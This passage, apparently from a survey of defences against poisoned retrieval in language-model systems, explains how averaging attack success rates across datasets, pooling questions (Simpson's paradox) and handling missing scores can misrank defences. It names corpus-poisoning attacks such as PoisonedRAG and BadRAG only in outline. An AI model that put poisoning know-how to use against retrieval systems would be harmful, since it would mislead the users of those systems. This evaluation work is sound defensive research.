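Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but they give the datasets different weights. Let a_i be the ASR on dataset i without the defence and b_i the rate with it, for m datasets of equal size. Then

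average of the reductions = (1/m) × Σ(1 − b_i / a_i)

reduction in the average = 1 − Σb_i / Σa_i.

The first formula weights every dataset equally. The second weights each dataset by a_i, so one where the attack hardly works has little influence. In the example, the four successful attacks on the second dataset count as much towards the 75% average as the 94 on the first. If the defence had missed one of those four, the average would have been 62.5%.

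Relative reductions are also lopsided, because they can't exceed 100% but increases have no such limit. A rise from 4% to 12% counts as a reduction of −200%, which in an average cancels out two datasets on which the defence stopped every attack. If the undefended rate is zero, as for BadRAG on BoolQ, the relative reduction is undefined, and the evaluator has to leave the dataset out or invent a value. Leaving it out hides any failures that the defence introduced there.

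Liu and colleagues describe a related case in research on reconstructing documents from the vectors stored for retrieval. In an experiment on clinical notes, the attack scored only 0.009 on the unprotected system, on a measure of text overlap that runs from 0 to 1. Any defence could then report a reduction close to 100%, even though the attack had barely worked without one.

The two formulas give similar results when the attack works reasonably well in every setting. For Bi and colleagues' ten models, whose undefended fooled rates all lie between 34% and 63%, the average of the relative reductions is 27.5% and the reduction in the average is 27.2%. Evaluators of poisoning defences can rarely assume such a narrow range, so it is safer to average the differences in percentage points and report the undefended rates beside them.

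### Pooling questions from different tests

Another way to summarise several tests is to pool their questions and calculate one rate. This can rank the worse defence first, even with no errors in the data. In the following invented example, each cell shows how many attacked questions received the attacker's answer.

| Questions | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 of 90 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
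| Hard | 6 of 10 (60%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| All | 15 of 100 (15%) | 41 of 100 (41%) |

B fails less often on the easy questions and on the hard ones, yet its overall failure rate is almost three times as high as A's. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It arises because the pooled rates use different weights:

A: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%

B: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 50% = 41%.

If half of each defence's questions had been easy, the rates would be 35% for A and 27.5% for B. Any other mix would also favour B, as long as it was the same for both. The paradox therefore can't occur when two defences are tested on the same questions under the same attacks, which is another reason to save the inputs and reuse them.

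Figures from different papers may not be comparable, because researchers choose their own questions. One team might sample at random, while another keeps only questions on which an attack has already worked, as Choudhary and colleagues partly did for their adaptive test. The second team's defence will look worse because it faces mostly hard questions. A defence will look better if the corpus contains several correct passages for each question.

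The number of attacked questions per dataset also varies, from 33 to 12,576 across the 21 evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed. The largest number comes from tests of D-SCAN, where the poisoned passages were noticeably longer than the clean ones. If all the questions were pooled, D-SCAN's largest dataset would count as much as 125 datasets of the usual 100 questions, and its poisoned passages, which are unusually easy to detect, would dominate the result.

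The mix of questions can also change within one paper if the scoring leaves some answers out. When Dahal and Xiong compared TrustRAG with other defences, they used only the questions on which the judge reached a verdict for both systems. On Natural Questions with five poisoned passages, KeywordAgg endorsed the target on 57% of the 79 questions left for its comparison, and the warning prompt did so on 91% of the 65 left for its own. Each defence is compared with TrustRAG on the same questions, but the 57% and the 91% come from different sets. The 34-point gap between them would probably remain if both were scored on the same questions, though a 5-point gap might not.

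An evaluator who has separate rates for easy and hard questions can correct for the mix by choosing one set of weights and applying it to every defence:

standardised rate = s_1 r_1 + s_2 r_2 + … + s_m r_m,

where r_i is the rate in group i and s_i is the share of questions that group would have in the system of interest. The groups must not depend on the defence. Suitable ones include the number of retrieved passages that support the right answer, or whether the undefended system gave the target. Grouping questions by whether the defence abstained would compare each defence on a different set again. If a paper gives only a single overall rate, no reader can make this correction.

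### When an average is useful

Averages are still worth calculating. RSB has 1,365 results for ASR with a defence on, too many to compare one by one when choosing a defence. Reporting only a few would be worse, since researchers could pick the ones that suited their own method. An operator can also use an average to predict how many attacks will succeed, provided its weights match the mix of attacks and questions in the operator's system.

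Averages also reduce noise. A success rate of 30% measured on 100 questions has a standard error of 4.6 points. The average over five datasets, each with its own 100 questions, has a standard error of about 2. The gain is smaller when several results come from the same questions. If m results have the same variance σ² and each pair has a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the average = (σ² / m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

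RSB runs seven targeted attacks on the same questions. The standard error of their average would be 1.7 points if the results were independent, but 3.5 points if the correlation between attacks, ρ, were 0.5. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of attacks on the same questions would only reduce the standard error to 3.2 points.

Evaluators should fix the weights before the first run and state them with the result. Weighting everything equally is also a choice, as the comparison between InstructRAG and RobustRAG shows. If evaluators don't know which attacks are likely, they can report the weight at which the ranking changes. They should also publish the result for every combination of dataset, model, attack and defence, with counts as well as percentages, so that readers can apply their own weights. Zhang and colleagues publish tables for each dataset, without which nobody could have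 found the swapped BoolQ figures or the effect of removing one attack.

It is best to calculate the difference between two defences on the same questions within each dataset and attack, then average those differences. This gives the same number as subtracting one defence's average from the other's if both have results for every combination, but the two numbers may differ if results are missing. With one poisoned passage, the target answer appeared in 60% of KeywordAgg's responses on HotpotQA and 42% on Natural Questions, an average of 51%. TrustRAG's rates were 60% and 46%. If Dahal and Xiong had run TrustRAG only on Natural Questions, its average would have been 46%, which would have looked better than KeywordAgg's 51% even though KeywordAgg did better on Natural Questions.

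Counting a missing score as zero causes a similar problem. Bi and colleagues score how well an agent recovers after it has begun to accept a false claim. An agent that never accepted one has nothing to recover from, so they mark its score as not applicable. Entering zero would have given the most careful agents the lowest averages. Bi and colleagues also report each of their six scores separately.

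Evaluators should report the worst result beside the average, because attackers can choose the method that works best. But the highest of many measured attack success rates is probably due partly to luck, so evaluators should retest that combination of dataset, model and attack on new questions before quoting its rate.

The last check is to remove each dataset, model and attack in turn, then each group of closely related attacks, and see whether the ranking changes. If a ranking depends on two versions of PoisonedRAG, removing only one may leave it unchanged and make it look more robust than it is.

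When any one of Bi and colleagues' ten models is left out, the average benefit of the defensive prompt stays between 11 and 15 points, so the finding that the prompt helps on average doesn't depend on a single model. But the average can still be a poor guide for a particular system. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the measured benefit was 0.8 points.
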